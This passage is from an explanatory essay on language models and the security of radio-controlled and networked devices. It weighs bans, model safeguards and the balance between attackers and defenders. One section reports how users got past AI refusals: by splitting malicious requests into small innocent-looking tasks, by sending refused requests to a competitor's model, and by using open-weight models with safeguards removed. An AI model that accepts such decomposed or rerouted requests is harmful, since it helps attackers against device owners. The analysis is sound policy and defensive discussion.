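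The narrower law makes more sense, because a ban would have stopped few capable attackers. The Lutron hobbyist succeeded with a cheap transmitter after a Flipper Zero failed. Ordinary ESP32 chips can now transmit too, and they are in so many household products that no government could realistically ban them. A ban on the Flipper Zero would mainly have affected people who want a convenient tool with instructions, including some petty thieves but also many people who test their own devices.

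### Safeguards in the models

An AI company can refuse to help, block suspicious requests or ban the user's account. In Anthropic's cases, these defences worked best when someone stated a harmful purpose openly. Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests from one Iranian hacker, but was less consistent when he split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. A Yemeni group used the same tactic to get help with rocket guidance software, although the safeguards blocked many of its requests.

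People can also respond to a refusal by switching to another model. One platform for biologists automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, and the air purifier's owner did the same by hand. Imperfect safeguards can still be useful. In another biology case, they limited a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave him much less help.

For radio, safeguards probably work better against exploits than against decoding. A request for code that takes over a router without its password is recognisably dangerous, but a request to explain 24 bits from a remote is not. Blocking requests of the second kind would frustrate many owners for each thief it stopped. Guru and colleagues describe a compromise for work that both attackers and defenders do, in which Anthropic blocks other users but lets verified security professionals continue.

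None of these defences constrain an open-weight model, because its user can remove the safeguards. Anthropic also warns that when another developer trains a model on Claude's answers without permission, that model gains Claude's abilities without its safeguards. Refusals by commercial models therefore delay misuse roughly until open-weight models catch up on the task.

### Whether defenders gain as much

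There is a good case that models help defenders at least as much as attackers. A manufacturer has the source code, a debug connection and as many test devices as it likes, while an attacker usually starts with compiled firmware, which Forescout found much more expensive to inspect. The manufacturer can also look for flaws before it sells the device, when they cost less to fix. Even after criminals had found the flaw in the administration tool, Google and the vendor dealt with it before the planned mass attack.

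Owners benefit too, because they can use language models to examine a product and rely less on the manufacturer's assurances. The sleep mask's owner, for example, learned through a model that the maker was exposing its customers' data.

Defenders have often been slow to fix flaws they already knew about. Broadcom knew about its flaw for eight years, and ASUS took six months to distribute a fix that its chip supplier had already written. Help Net Security points out that many sensors and industrial controllers have no central way to receive updates, so unfixed flaws accumulate each year. A model that finds more flaws in such devices helps attackers immediately, but helps defenders only if someone can install a patch or replace the device.

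Defenders therefore probably gain more from language models in products that are still in development or that update themselves, and attackers gain more in old ones. Old devices will stay in use for a long time. If every router sold after December 2027 were secure, and owners replaced the older ones at a steady rate over ten years, half of the older routers would still be running at the end of 2032. By then, the models available to attackers would have had five more years to improve.

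Models might also help with the old devices. A volunteer who can analyse closed firmware could write a patch for a router that its maker has abandoned, much as Alex Beale wrote new firmware for a LoRa chip. But if the router accepts only firmware signed by the maker, it will reject the patch as well as malware. Manufacturers could solve this by letting owners install their own firmware when support ends, provided that installation requires pressing a button inside the case and can't be done by radio.
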